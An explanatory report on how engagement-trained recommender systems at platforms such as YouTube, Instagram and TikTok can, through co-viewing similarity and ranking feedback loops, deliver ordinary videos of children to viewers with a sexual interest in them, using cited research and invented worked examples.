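# How engagement-trained recommenders deliver ordinary videos of children to viewers with a sexual interest in them

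## Background: what a recommender is trained to do, and where the harm lies

A recommender is a system that chooses which posts, videos or accounts a user of an online platform sees next. YouTube, Instagram and TikTok each run several, and all of them learn mainly from records of what people watch, like and comment on. In June 2019, The New York Times' *On YouTube's Digital Playground, an Open Gate for Pedophiles* described how YouTube's recommender had been recommending home videos of children, including one of a Brazilian girl and her friend in a pool, to viewers with an apparent sexual interest in children. The girl's mother called the video innocent, and nothing suggests that anyone at YouTube wanted it to reach those viewers. The harm came from delivering such videos to them, which the recommender did while working more or less as its designers intended.

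### What goes in, what comes out

A recommender learns mainly from engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, follows and the seconds a user spends on a video before swiping away. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of recommender specialists, lists other inputs too, such as the user's age and location, the time of day, and properties of the item like its topic. But behavioural data far exceeds the rest in volume. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* roughly estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos.

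What comes out is an ordered list, which the app displays as a feed, a sidebar or the next video to play.

A recommender is trained on a log of items the platform has shown to users and what each user did in response. Training adjusts a statistical model's internal numbers until it can predict the recorded reaction from the user and the item. The platform then uses the model to predict how a user will react to items they have not yet seen, and puts the most promising ones first. Companies have larger goals, such as advertising revenue and users who keep coming back, but according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, nobody can measure what a single recommendation contributes to those goals. Engagement can be measured within seconds for every item shown, so the platform optimizes it as a proxy for what it wants.

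No platform can run a careful prediction on billions of items each time someone opens an app, so platforms select items in stages. Moehring and colleagues describe a typical sequence. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then quickly selects items that might suit the user, using little computation. Ranking scores every candidate, and a final pass changes the order, for instance to avoid ten clips in a row from one account. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a real example in code that X published. X's main feed starts with about 1,700 candidate posts, and machine-learning models predict how the user will engage with each one. Filters before and after ranking drop posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last step mixes in advertisements.

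The score is often a weighted sum. For each candidate the model estimates the probability of each possible action, and the system computes something like

score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(comment) + w₃ · P(share) + …

where engineers choose the weights w. In documentation that X (then Twitter) released in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Nothing in a formula of this kind refers to why a person might like, comment or share. The safety checks sit elsewhere in the sequence, and they mostly concern the item: once a video has passed them, the ranking model treats it as fair game for whoever is likely to engage.

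### Using the item, or using its viewers

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, most large recommenders predict whether a user will engage with a post by looking at how similar users engaged with similar posts. The predictions therefore depend on what makes two posts similar, and there are two quite different ways to decide that.

A recommender can judge whether two videos are related by looking at their content or their viewers. Two videos with "birthday party" in the title, for example, are probably alike. If many of the same people engaged with both videos (co-engagement), the system treats the videos as related, based on a calculation of how much their audiences overlap. Recommending from such patterns is called collaborative filtering, and it works without any description of what the videos show. A new upload has no viewers yet, so the system has to rely on content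 at first. As views accumulate, it relies mainly on viewers' behaviour.

For *An Educational Tool for Learning about Social Media Tracking, Profiling, and Recommendation*, Pope, Kahila and colleagues (2024) built a toy image feed with 727 pictures that schoolchildren could scroll through while a second screen displayed the data they were generating. After a session with 18 learners, the tool could already use co-engagement to map which pictures belonged together. The pictures also had labels, which improved the recommendations, but the tool could work without them as long as it had behaviour from many users.

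Large commercial systems increasingly combine evidence from a video's content with evidence from viewers' behaviour. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommender in production at YouTube, built on a large language model (the type of AI model behind chatbots). It gives each video a short code derived from its content. Training also makes the codes more similar for videos that people tend to watch in the same stretch of viewing. The model then learns from watch histories and clicks to generate the codes of the videos a user is likely to choose next. *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (2026) reports that Snapchat has launched a system of the same general type. Even a model that can recognise that a video shows children at a birthday party still has to learn from behaviour who wants to watch it.

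A recommender can serve an interest that nobody programmed into it. Some years ago, Black users of Netflix complained that the service was choosing film thumbnails for them by race. Netflix replied that it never asks about race. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains that both can be right, because viewing history reflects race to some degree and personalizing on it can reproduce the category. A sexual interest in children also leaves traces in viewing history. In July 2026, answering news reports about advertisements on Instagram in India, Meta's *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026) called it "categorically inaccurate" that the company would knowingly target ads featuring children at people with an inappropriate interest in them. That may well be true, but a system that personalizes on viewing history can direct such content to these people without anyone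 at the company knowing.

### Three kinds of material

Public discussion often groups together kinds of images and videos that differ in legal status and in what a platform can do about them.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal to possess or share. ECPAT, an international network against the sexual exploitation of children, advises against the older phrase "child pornography" in its *Overview Terminology Guidelines 2025* because such material is itself a form of abuse. Platforms remove CSAM and report it to the authorities, which in the United States they do through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

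A wider category is content that breaks a platform's rules by sexualizing minors, whether or not it is also a crime. *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation* (Greijer and Doek, 2025) lists "sexualised images of children" separately from CSAM. YouTube's *Child safety policy* bans content that sexually exploits minors, and Meta's *Child Sexual Exploitation, Abuse, and Nudity* policy has separate headings for soliciting, inappropriate interactions with children, and sexualization. Meta reported removing 36 million pieces of content for child exploitation in 2025, but that total does not separate illegal material from the rest.

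This report is about ordinary child videos, meaning videos of children that break no law or platform rule and that nobody made to be sexual, such as a school concert or a toddler's first steps. YouTube's *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families* (2019), published in the same month as the newspaper investigation, stated that the vast majority of videos featuring minors on the site, including those in the news reports, broke no rule and were "innocently posted". The company meant this partly as a defence, but it also describes the difficulty, since even a moderation system that worked perfectly would have left those videos up and available to recommend.

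Real feeds mix these categories. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch, whose research led to the newspaper's story, report in *The implications of venturing down the rabbit hole* (2019) that they looked at only a few of the videos. Most if not all seemed lawful in the United States, but some certainly broke YouTube's terms. Some channels appeared to belong to a parent or a child, while others had uploaded videos of many different children, which is harder to explain innocently. A clip that is ordinary on a family's channel can become exploitative in a stranger's collection, and YouTube's 2019 statement named "aggregating videos of minors in potentially exploitative ways" as a concern of its child safety work. A recommender that shows such clips one after another produces much the same collection, but no uploader is responsible for assembling it.

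### Who is watching

"Sexualizing audience" means the viewers who watch ordinary videos of children out of sexual interest. The term includes viewers who have never committed an offence, because sexual interest in children and offending overlap much less than people assume.

Woodlock, Whitten and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating Men With Sexual Interest in Children*, surveyed 4,918 men in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, weighting the samples to match each country's census. Of these men, 5.5% reported a sexual interest in children but no sexual behaviour involving minors, 6.4% reported such behaviour without the interest, and 4.6% reported both. A little over half of the men with the interest therefore reported no such behaviour, and more than half of those who reported the behaviour did not report the interest. These figures need caution because the two measures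 used different age limits. Interest meant attraction to someone of 15 or younger, or agreeing that one would have sexual contact with a child under 15 if nobody would find out. Behaviour covered anyone under 18, so it included some conduct that was legal where it took place. Other research has found a similar pattern, though. *Viewing Time Behavior in a Diverse Sample* cites repeated findings that many men with paedophilia never abuse a child, and studies of convicted men in which those attracted mainly to adults committed up to half or more of the offences.

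The size of the group depends heavily on definitions. *Scoring Algorithms to Optimize Viewing Time Measures of Sexual Interest in Children* reports a systematic review in which average estimates ranged from 2.1% to 24%. When studies at high risk of bias were excluded, the averages were 2.1% for interest in prepubescent children and 2.6% for interest in pubescent children. A family video normally draws a few dozen relatives and friends. Even at the low estimates, a tiny fraction of the users with this interest on a large platform would outnumber them.

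Platforms cannot observe any of this directly. They record that an account watched a video to the end, but Moehring and colleagues class watch time, likes and comments as ambiguous signals. Grandparents, new parents, teachers looking for ideas and, above all, other children also watch videos of children to the end. The history of a viewer who sexualizes children may not stand out either, since most such viewers presumably watch plenty of other things as well. Most people with a sexual interest in children are also attracted to adults, and *Distinguishing Pedohebephebophilic Actors and Non-Actors* cites a survey in which only 12 of 8,718 respondents were more attracted to children under 12 than to adults.

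### Who is harmed, and how good the evidence is

Most thinking about harmful recommendations concerns the viewer. YouTube's *A Balanced Content Experience*, for example, describes working with advisers to identify videos that are "innocuous in a single view" but may hurt some teenagers with repetition. In the case this report covers, the person at risk is the child in the video, who may have no account and whose dissatisfaction will never register as a drop in engagement. The harm is audience-level, meaning that it depends on who receives the video and what else they receive, so it cannot be identified from the video alone.

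**Unwanted contact and sexual comments.** Viewers can usually contact whoever posted a public video. Moehring and colleagues note that harassment and sexual advances do not happen through a recommender itself, but that recommenders can promote the contacts and groups from which they come. Such approaches to children almost certainly occur, since platforms have written rules against them, and YouTube restricts live features and disables comments on videos that may put minors at risk. These measures do not show how many approaches begin with a recommended video.

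**Copying and reuse.** *Mindful sharenting*, a study of parents who post about their children, cites research that found children's photos taken from social media and shared on child abuse image sites. It also describes "digital kidnapping", in which strangers repost a child's pictures as if the child were their own. *Sharenting* adds that parents lose effective control of an image once it is online and generally struggle to get it removed. The evidence that copying happens is reasonably good, but the evidence on how often it happens is much weaker. The claim that recommenders contribute to copying is an inference, based on the idea that a video shown to more people who might want to keep it will probably be saved by more of them.

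A recommender that groups videos by shared viewers also brings those viewers together on the same pages. YouTube disabled comments on many videos of children in February 2019 after an outcry over paedophiles using the comments to guide one another, according to MIT Technology Review's *YouTube's algorithms make it easier for pedophiles to find more videos* (2019). Jonas Kaiser, one of the researchers behind the 2019 findings, said in the Berkman Klein Center's *How YouTube was recommending kids' videos to pedophiles* that the algorithm forces nobody to click, but it creates a setting in which going further is easier.

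**Escalation.** The most serious fear is that a steady supply of such videos strengthens a viewer's sexual interest in children, or moves some viewers towards illegal material or towards abusing a child. Research on offenders gives grounds for taking this seriously. *Assessing Pedophilic Sexual Interest* puts paedophilia at between 1% and 5% of the general population and between 27% and 70% of people who have offended against a child, and describes the interest as relevant to both the onset and the persistence of offending. But many people with the interest never act on it, and among those already convicted it only modestly predicts a further offence, with an effect of about a third of a standard deviation in the research that *Viewing Time Behavior in a Diverse Sample* cites. These studies examine people's interests and histories, and none compares similar viewers who did and did not receive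 a recommended feed, so escalation caused by the feed is best treated as plausible but unmeasured.

Children can do little to fill the gaps. A child can report a frightening message, but not a copy of a video saved on a stranger's computer or people who watch without commenting. The only evidence the Brazilian mother had was the view count.

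## How shared viewers decide which videos belong together

Besides the view count on the Brazilian girl's video, YouTube has a record of which accounts watched it and what else they watched. Collaborative filtering uses such records to measure which videos go together. The oldest form of the method requires little more than counting and a square root.

### Counting the viewers two videos share

A platform's viewing history can be represented as a table with one row for every user and one column for every video. A cell holds a 1 if the user watched the video and a 0 if not. (Real systems often store more detail, such as how much of the video the user watched.) Almost every cell is 0, because even a heavy user sees a tiny fraction of the platform's videos.

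Early recommenders looked for users with similar histories and suggested to each what the others had already chosen. On a big site this takes too long, because the program has to search through millions of customers while one of them waits for a page to load. In *Amazon.com Recommendations*, Linden, Smith and York (2003) explained how Amazon, which then had more than 29 million customers, avoided this search by comparing products instead. For each product, the program goes through every customer who bought it and notes what else that customer bought. It then computes a similarity for each pair of products bought by the same customer and stores the results in a table, all before anyone opens the site. When a customer does, the program only has to look up the products similar to that customer's purchases and merge the lists, which according to Linden and colleagues works well with as few as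 two or three purchases. The procedure is the same for videos, with views in place of purchases.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine. A column of 1s and 0s can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per user, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common:

similarity(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

With only 1s and 0s in the table this becomes very simple. The top of the fraction counts the users who watched both videos, and the length of each arrow is the square root of its number of viewers. So

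similarity(A, B) = viewers in common / √(viewers of A × viewers of B)

What A and B show appears nowhere in the formula.

### An invented example

Suppose video A is a home video of a child with 100 viewers. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Compared with video A | Viewers | Viewers shared with A | Similarity to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another upload by the same family | 90 | 70 | 0.74 |
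| Video B, a home video of a child in another country | 80 | 45 | 0.50 |
| A clip from the local football club | 400 | 6 | 0.03 |
| A popular family channel | 1,000,000 | 40 | 0.004 |

For video B, the calculation is 45 / √(100 × 80), or 45 / 89.4, which gives 0.50. For the popular channel, it is 40 / √(100 × 1,000,000), or 40 / 10,000, which gives 0.004. B and the channel share similar numbers of viewers with A, 45 and 40, but dividing by audience size makes B's score more than a hundred times higher.

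The division corrects for popularity. If this invented platform has 2.5 million users, the popular channel reaches 40% of them, so about 40 of any 100 users picked at random would be its viewers. Its overlap with A is what chance would produce, so it is no evidence about A. Video B reaches only 80 of the 2.5 million, so chance would produce practically no overlap, and the 45 viewers it shares with A must have some common reason for watching both. The same reasoning applies when a program compares customers instead of products. Linden and colleagues describe weighting each item by the inverse of its number of buyers, "making less well-known items much more relevant". Without such a correction, a shop would recommend its bestsellers to everyone.

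The correction also means that a small group of people who consistently watch the same obscure videos can be enough to link those videos. Suppose only 10 of A's 100 viewers belong to a sexualizing audience, and all 10 have also watched B, while nobody else has watched both. The similarity drops to 0.11, which is still almost four times that of the football clip and nearly thirty times that of the popular channel. Much of what A's other 90 viewers watch is either so popular that the overlap hardly counts or so obscure that only one of them has seen it.

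Relatives are a consistent audience too, which is why the family's other upload tops the table. The sexualizing audience need not take over the whole list of A's neighbours, but it can easily determine which strangers' videos appear on it. Other groups, such as classmates or children who watch other children's videos, also influence which videos appear, and they may well be larger. Very small overlaps are unreliable. Two videos whose only viewer is the same person would get a perfect score of 1, so engineers commonly require a minimum number of shared viewers or shrink scores based on only a few. That minimum determines how small a group can still link two videos.

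Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, told The Wall Street Journal that "niche content provides a much stronger signal than general interest content." The Journal's report, which was about Instagram, also ran on Fox Business as *Instagram’s algorithm delivers toxic video mix to adults who follow children*. In the invented example, 40% of users watch the popular channel but almost nobody watches both A and B, so a recommender can predict far more about a viewer who watches both.

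### Clusters without names

Once every pair of videos has a similarity score, the scores define a graph in which each video is a point and a line joins any two videos whose score is high enough. A cluster is a set of points with many lines among themselves and few to other points. Standard algorithms can find clusters from the lines alone.

The classroom tool by Pope and colleagues shows this process live, with each pupil as a point. It compares the pupils' recorded tastes by cosine similarity and links similar pupils with lines that pull like springs, while all the points push one another away. Groups form on the screen as the class scrolls. The pupils can see that the people in each group have similar profiles, whether or not they are friends or follow each other.

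A clustering algorithm numbers each cluster and lists its members. One cluster of home videos might exist because the families belong to the same swimming club, another because a class of eight-year-olds watches everything its members post, and a third because its audience sexualizes the children. All three look alike in the graph, as small audiences with heavy overlap. *SafeScreen* (Zhao, Gadiputi and Yuan, 2026), a proposal for choosing videos for vulnerable people such as dementia patients, notes that such representations answer "similar to what?" but not "safe for who?" When Kaiser and Rauchfleisch mapped YouTube channels from the outside in 2019, they had to look at a cluster's contents to understand it.

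This simple version also gives every viewer the same list of related videos. If B ranks high on A's list, it may appear beside A for the child's grandmother as well as for someone with a sexual interest in children. The grandmother will probably ignore it. Later methods tailor the list to each viewer, so she may never see B, and the people most likely to notice something wrong can no longer see what other viewers are shown.

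### From counts to learned positions

Counting shared viewers has an obvious weakness, which is that two videos with no viewer in common always score 0. Matrix factorization, a method that became popular in the 2000s, gets round this by compressing the table. It gives every user u a short list of numbers p and every video i a list q of the same length, perhaps a hundred numbers each, and chooses them so that multiplying the two lists together comes close to reproducing the table:

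r(u, i) ≈ p(u) · q(i)

Here r is the entry in the table. Training starts from random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the total squared error, with a penalty for large values to keep the model from simply memorizing the entries. Nobody decides what any of the numbers mean. The lists of numbers are called embeddings, and they place users and videos in one space where closer means more similar.

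The model has to reuse patterns because a hundred numbers cannot store millions of separate facts, and this reuse links videos indirectly. Suppose videos A and C share no viewers, but both share many with B. The cosine similarity of A and C is 0, but factorization will tend to place them close together because both fit the same viewing pattern. The recommender can then show C to someone who has watched A, even if nobody has ever watched both.

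Compression can also lose the viewing patterns of a small group. Linden and colleagues warned that reducing the dimensions of the item space tends to eliminate items that few customers have bought. If a model uses too few numbers per video, those numbers capture common interests such as football and pop music, and the habits of a few thousand people remain as unexplained error. Larger models can represent much finer patterns.

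YouTube has gone through several of these stages. By YouTube's account, its early system ranked videos by popularity to fill one big "Trending" page, where a home video with a few dozen views would never have appeared. Zhao and colleagues write that by 2010 the recommender relied on watch histories and co-viewing patterns. *The YouTube video recommendation system* (Davidson, Liebald and colleagues, 2010) reported that recommendations produced about 60% of all video clicks from the home page, and that co-viewing recommendations performed about twice as well as a list of the most viewed videos. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) then described a replacement with two neural networks, one that generates candidates and one that ranks them, and credited deep learning with dramatic improvements.

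Many platforms now generate candidates with a two-tower model, which consists of two neural networks. One turns all the data the platform has on a user into an embedding, and the other does the same for an item. In the production system that *From Sessions to Serving* (2026) describes, the user network combines the user's activity in the current session with a summary of their longer history. The score is again the cosine, here between the two learned embeddings, and the system selects the items whose embeddings are nearest to the user's as candidates. Meta's recommenders use a "fleet" of user embeddings, according to *Mosaic* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

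The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), by two teams at TikTok, gives the standard way to train such a model. The model receives a user, an item the user really engaged with, and a batch of other items, and training adjusts both networks to raise

exp(u · v / τ) / [ exp(u · v / τ) + Σ exp(u · v′ / τ) ]

where u is the user's embedding, v is that of the right item, the v′ are those of the others, and τ is a setting that controls how sharply the model separates them. Training pulls the user towards the right item and pushes the user away from the rest.

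A version of dividing by audience size survives in this training. The other items usually come from what different users in the same batch engaged with, so popular videos turn up among the wrong answers much more often than obscure ones, and training pushes them down more. In theory, the score settles near the logarithm of

P(video | user) / P(video)

which measures how much likelier this user is than an average one to watch the video. In the invented example, someone who watched A is about 14,000 times as likely as the average user to have watched B, and exactly as likely as the average user to have watched the popular channel. Engineers can correct for this effect, and many do, so how strongly a given platform still favours the obscure match depends on choices that outsiders mostly cannot see.

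### What large platforms run in 2025 and 2026

The largest recommenders increasingly treat a user's history as a sequence and predict what comes next, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. The YouTube model by He and colleagues takes in roughly the last 100 videos in their reported scaling experiments. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Item IDs*, extended the history to 2,000 videos on a short-video platform with billions of users. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, describes handling up to 100,000 by grouping similar videos and keeping a representative of each group. The length of the history probably matters a lot for viewers whose sexual interest in children is one of many interests. If one video in fifty reflects that interest, a history of 100 contains two such videos, which could easily be there by chance, while a history of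 2,000 contains forty.

A generative recommender goes a step further. Like the YouTube model, it produces the short code of the next video directly instead of scoring a list of candidates. The *OneRec Technical Report* sets out how Kuaishou makes its codes, each of which consists of a few numbers:

1. A model takes in the caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five frames of a video and condenses them into embeddings.
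2. Training pulls together the embeddings of videos that similar users engage with. A second exercise, in which the model has to write the video's caption, keeps it from losing track of the content.
3. An algorithm sorts all the embeddings into clusters, and the number of a video's cluster becomes the first part of its code.
4. The algorithm subtracts the centre of the cluster from each embedding and sorts what is left over into clusters again, which gives the second part. One more round gives the third.

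The result works like a postal address, from the broad region down to the street. Given a history h, the model predicts the code c₁c₂c₃ one part at a time:

P(code | h) = P(c₁ | h) · P(c₂ | h, c₁) · P(c₃ | h, c₁, c₂)

At the time of the report, this system handled about a quarter of Kuaishou's requests. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial on such codes, lists other deployments at Google and Meta, where ranking models use the codes as an input. *LIGE-GR* (2026) reports week-long trials of a generative recommender on Instagram Reels, each with about 3% of users in the treatment group.

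TikTok's *X-Rec Technical Report* describes a newer method that can cover several of a user's interests separately. A two-tower model usually places each user at a single point, so someone who likes both football and baking may land somewhere in between, where the nearest videos suit neither interest. X-Rec first predicts which cluster the next video will come from, then generates a position within it, and repeats this several times to cover different interests. TikTok has deployed it for one category of content, where engagement rose by about 4%, although engagement across the app rose by only about 0.01%. Separating interests should help anyone with an unusual hobby, but the older design also blurred a sexual interest in children into the rest of a person's viewing, and a model that keeps interests apart would probably blur it less. This is an inference from how the method works, and the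 report does not test it.

### Whether content features weaken the effect

Newer systems rely much more on what a video contains, and one might hope that this loosens the grip of the audience. A code that rests on content alone would put a birthday party with millions of other birthday parties, whoever watches them. Some evidence points that way. *Restoring Collaborative Signals in Semantic-ID Generative Recommendation via Personalized Natural Language* (2026) argues that content and shared viewing compete for space in the same small code, and that codes built mainly from content lose some of the structure that comes from shared viewers. Sun and colleagues keep only the first two parts of the code for the videos in a user's history, which is fine enough to separate one genre of computer game from another. At that resolution, a grandparent's history and that of a sexualizing viewer might both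 read as "family videos". (The model still receives a finer code for each candidate video and for the last one watched.)

Engineers have a strong incentive to restore the lost structure, however, because it improves predictions. The same paper on restoring collaborative signals does so by factorizing a table of which videos people view together. Liu and Bai (2026), in *CAMIE*, found that content-only training represented Snap's product advertisements in a way that did not match shoppers' behavior, so they retrained their content model on pairs of products that the same people had engaged with. Purchases and other conversions rose by about 11% compared with the image-and-text model it replaced. At YouTube, He and colleagues tested their codes with and without training on videos that people watch together. The right video was among the model's top ten predictions 14.4% of the time with this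 training, compared with 12.6% without it. Most of that accuracy comes from content, but co-viewing adds enough that a company would not willingly give it up.

Co-viewing data can shape a recommender even when its only input is the video itself. *Content-based Related Video Recommendations*, a demo from Google Research, describes a model that receives a video's images but no clicks or titles. The model was trained to predict which videos a co-viewing system had already marked as related, so it learned to pick out visual features associated with shared audiences. It uses those features to place each new upload in a 1,024-dimensional space, and the paper reports that the results go beyond simple visual similarity. A model like this can guess who will watch a video before anyone has watched it.

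That ability is a large part of why companies want content features. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) uses embeddings learned from behaviour for established titles, and content and descriptions for new ones. It randomly hides the learned embeddings during training so that the model learns to work without them. *Tokens are All You Need* (2026) describes a video service whose codes already carried collaborative information. Adding content information to help with new videos raised satisfied engagement on the watch page by 0.8%. The effect on new uploads can be much larger. When Sun and colleagues replaced video identifiers in the watch history with content codes, satisfied views rose by 0.86% overall and by 6.81% for recently uploaded videos. A model built by He and colleagues recommended 2.6 times as many different long videos as the older system,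 and 13 times as many different short ones.

Content features could place an ordinary new video of a child next to videos with a sexualizing audience from the first hour, before that audience has found it. Whether this happens depends on whether the videos that audience prefers share something a model can detect in images, sound or text. If they do, training on shared viewers pushes the model to detect it. If the audience's choices are closer to random, or its viewing makes up too little of the training data to matter, the model will learn nothing about those preferences and will place new videos among ordinary family clips. No published experiment tests this. Content features probably carry the effect to new videos more than they weaken it, because nearly all the systems described here use shared viewing somewhere in training, and the companies that measured its contribution found it useful.

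### What is known and what is inferred

The methods in this section are well documented, often by the companies that run them, but their effect on ordinary videos of children is not. Platforms do not publish the embeddings of these videos, lists of their nearest neighbours or figures for how much their audiences overlap, and some of that information would be dangerous to release. The claim that recommenders group these videos by shared viewers is therefore an inference, and Meta has not helped to settle it. According to Fox Business, the company declined to comment on why its algorithms had compiled streams of videos showing children alongside sexual content.

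The inference is still fairly strong. Experts who reviewed the Journal's tests concluded that Meta's behaviour tracking had detected that some users who follow preteen girls will engage with videos that sexualize children. Similarity of content also cannot easily explain why accounts that followed only young gymnasts, cheerleaders and influencers received adult sexual videos. Those videos presumably share some viewers with gymnastics videos, but they have little else in common. Another explanation is that Instagram tries sexual content on many new adult accounts, whatever they follow. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require comparison accounts that followed something else, or the neighbour lists that only the platform has.

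## How ranking and feedback hand a video to its most engaged viewers

A home video can become a candidate for a stranger's feed because the stranger has watched other videos with much the same audience. Ranking then narrows hundreds of candidates to the few the stranger sees. The ranking model predicts how the stranger will respond to each video, and the actual response becomes data for the next prediction. This feedback loop can turn a difference in how eagerly two groups watch a video into a much larger difference in how often each group is shown it.

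### What the ranking model predicts

Instagram's Explore section shows users posts from accounts they don't follow. According to an engineering post by Meta (2023), a light model first cuts thousands of candidates to about 100. A heavier model then estimates how likely the user is to click on each post, like it or ask to see fewer posts like it. Each post's score is the usual weighted sum of these estimates, but the chance of a "see less" request lowers it.

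For video, platforms also predict how long someone will watch. A simplified TikTok formula, which Gizmodo took from an internal document that The New York Times had reviewed, adds expected playing time to the chances of a like, a comment and a play. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, last updated in November 2025, lists the main predictions for Instagram's short videos, called reels. They include whether the user will leave within three seconds, watch longer than 95% of the people who watched reels of the same length, comment, reshare the reel or follow its author. Some inputs describe other people's behaviour, such as how often viewers skipped the reel within two seconds and how many followers it has brought its author. Early viewers therefore influence the predictions for later viewers.

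The same video can score very differently for two strangers. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Predicted action | Weight | Typical stranger | Viewer who sexualizes children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches to the end | 1 | 5% | 60% |
| Likes | 2 | 1% | 10% |
| Follows the account | 5 | 0.1% | 4% |
| Comments | 5 | 0.1% | 2% |
| **Score** | | **0.08** | **1.10** |

If a video needs a score of 0.5 to rank above competing videos, this one appears only in the second person's feed. It could easily score as high for a grandmother who watches to the end, likes and comments as it does for the viewer in the last column.

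Some terms in ranking formulas lower a video's score. The ranking code that X published in 2026 gives negative weights to the chance that a user will block or mute the author or report the post, according to PPC Land. An Instagram formula from 2020 multiplied its terms, so a high chance that a user would choose "not interested" lowered the score however likely they were to like the video. These terms protect viewers from videos they dislike, but someone with a sexual interest in children is unlikely to report a video they want to see.

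X's model also scores each post independently of the others in the same batch, which keeps scores consistent and lets the system reuse them. A video of a child therefore gets the same score whether the other candidates are football clips or more videos of children. The final pass can keep one author's posts apart, but that would not separate ten videos of children from ten different families.

### Trying a new video on small groups

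A new upload has no record of engagement, so platforms test it. Instagram's *Helping creators of all sizes break through* (2025) explains that a new reel goes to followers and to a small group of non-followers the system predicts will enjoy it. The reels that do best go to a slightly wider group, the best of those go to a wider one still, and so on. Instagram does not give the group sizes or the scores a reel needs. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) simulates such a platform. In the simulation, a new video is first shown 200 to 500 times and is released more widely if over 15% of those showings lead to engagement, but the modellers chose those numbers themselves.

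Google reserves part of its traffic for new items, which compete only with one another. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts how many times a new item must be shown before the main recommender picks it up. Promising items get that number of showings, and borderline ones get the maximum. Unpromising items, which probably include most home videos, get showings in proportion to how well the first viewers respond.

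*SocRipple* (Jaspal, Dalwani and Ramineni, 2025), a paper by engineers at Meta, shows how a video's early viewers determine its later ones. The system first shows a new video to the uploader's followers and records who engages with it. When another user opens their feed, the system finds the people whose past engagement most resembles that user's. It checks which new videos those people engaged with in the past 24 hours and sends the best-supported ones to ranking. In a two-week trial on a large video platform, the share of distribution going to videos less than a day old rose 36%, and users engaged with them at the same rate as before.

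Jaspal and colleagues also tried spreading new videos through viewers' social connections. The system's top 200 suggestions then included 6.7% of the new videos people went on to engage with, compared with 13.2% when it matched viewers by similar tastes. Friends of friends may well know the family in a video, while people with similar tastes could live anywhere. If some of the early viewers belong to a sexualizing audience, matching by taste will target more people like them.

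### How the odds multiply

A simple model shows how fast this can go. Suppose the platform shows a video in rounds, and each group's share of the next round equals its share of the engagement in the last one. Let s be the share of showings that goes to the sexualizing audience, a the rate at which that audience engages, and b the rate for everyone else. The sexualizing audience then produces s · a of the engagement and everyone else produces (1 − s) · b, so the share in the next round is

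s′ = s · a / [ s · a + (1 − s) · b ]

The share going to everyone else is (1 − s) · b divided by the same total. Dividing one share by the other cancels the total and leaves the odds:

s′ / (1 − s′) = [ s / (1 − s) ] × (a / b)

Each round multiplies the odds that a showing goes to the sexualizing audience by a / b, where a is that audience's engagement rate and b is the rate for other viewers. After n rounds, the odds are (a / b)ⁿ times their starting value, so they grow exponentially when a is greater than b.

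Suppose 1% of the first showings go to the sexualizing audience, which engages 60% of the time, while everyone else engages 5% of the time. The ratio is 12. The starting odds are 1 to 99, and they become 12 to 99, then 144 to 99, then 1,728 to 99. With 1,000 showings in every round, it looks like this:

| Showings | To the sexualizing audience | To everyone else | Overall engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
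| At the start | 10 | 990 | 5.6% |
| After one round | 108 | 892 | 10.9% |
| After two rounds | 593 | 407 | 37.6% |
| After three rounds | 946 | 54 | 57.0% |

The sexualizing audience's share rises from 1% to about 11%, then 59%, then 95%. The overall engagement rate rises tenfold, although neither group behaves differently. An engineer who saw only the last column would conclude that the recommender was getting better at finding the right viewers for this video.

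### How far the model holds

The result depends heavily on the ratio, which no platform has published. At a ratio of 12, the sexualizing audience receives most of the showings after two rounds. At a ratio of 2 this takes seven rounds, and at 1.2 it takes about 25, by which time many home videos will have stopped circulating. A minimum engagement rate for wider release could also end the process early. The video in the example starts with 5.6% engagement, so it would fall short of the simulated platform's 15% minimum. To reach that minimum with strangers alone, about 18% of its first showings would have to go to the sexualizing audience. Enthusiastic relatives could also lift it over the minimum, as could candidate generation that had already matched it with the sexualizing audience.

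The loop distorts a video's audience most when the video stays small, as most home videos do, because a widely shown video runs out of sexualizing viewers. On the invented platform from the previous section, which has 2.5 million users, that group is 1% of users, or 25,000 people. Suppose showings grow tenfold each round, from 1,000 to 10,000, 100,000 and a million, and nobody sees the video twice. In the third batch, 59,000 showings would go to the group under the model, but it has only 25,000 members, so the rest go to other people. After the fourth batch, practically the whole group has seen the video, yet it accounts for only about 2% of all showings. If the video instead stays at 1,000 showings a round, the group does not run out and receives about 1,660 of the first 4,000 showings.

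Exploration, which means showing people things the system is unsure they will like, slows the loop but does not stop it. If a fifth of each round goes to users picked at random, the sexualizing audience's share rises to 9%, 43% and 72% over three rounds and levels off at about 78%. The result is the same if the recommender sends that fifth to random people by mistake because it misjudges who resembles the early viewers. A fifth would be a lot to set aside deliberately, since recommending less certain content often reduces engagement in the short term, as *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) points out. Exploration also gives obscure videos showings they would not otherwise get. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) describes a production test in which exploration greatly increased showings of videos that had few. Diversity rules can limit how many similar videos one person receives in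 a sitting, but each video can still go mainly to the same kind of person.

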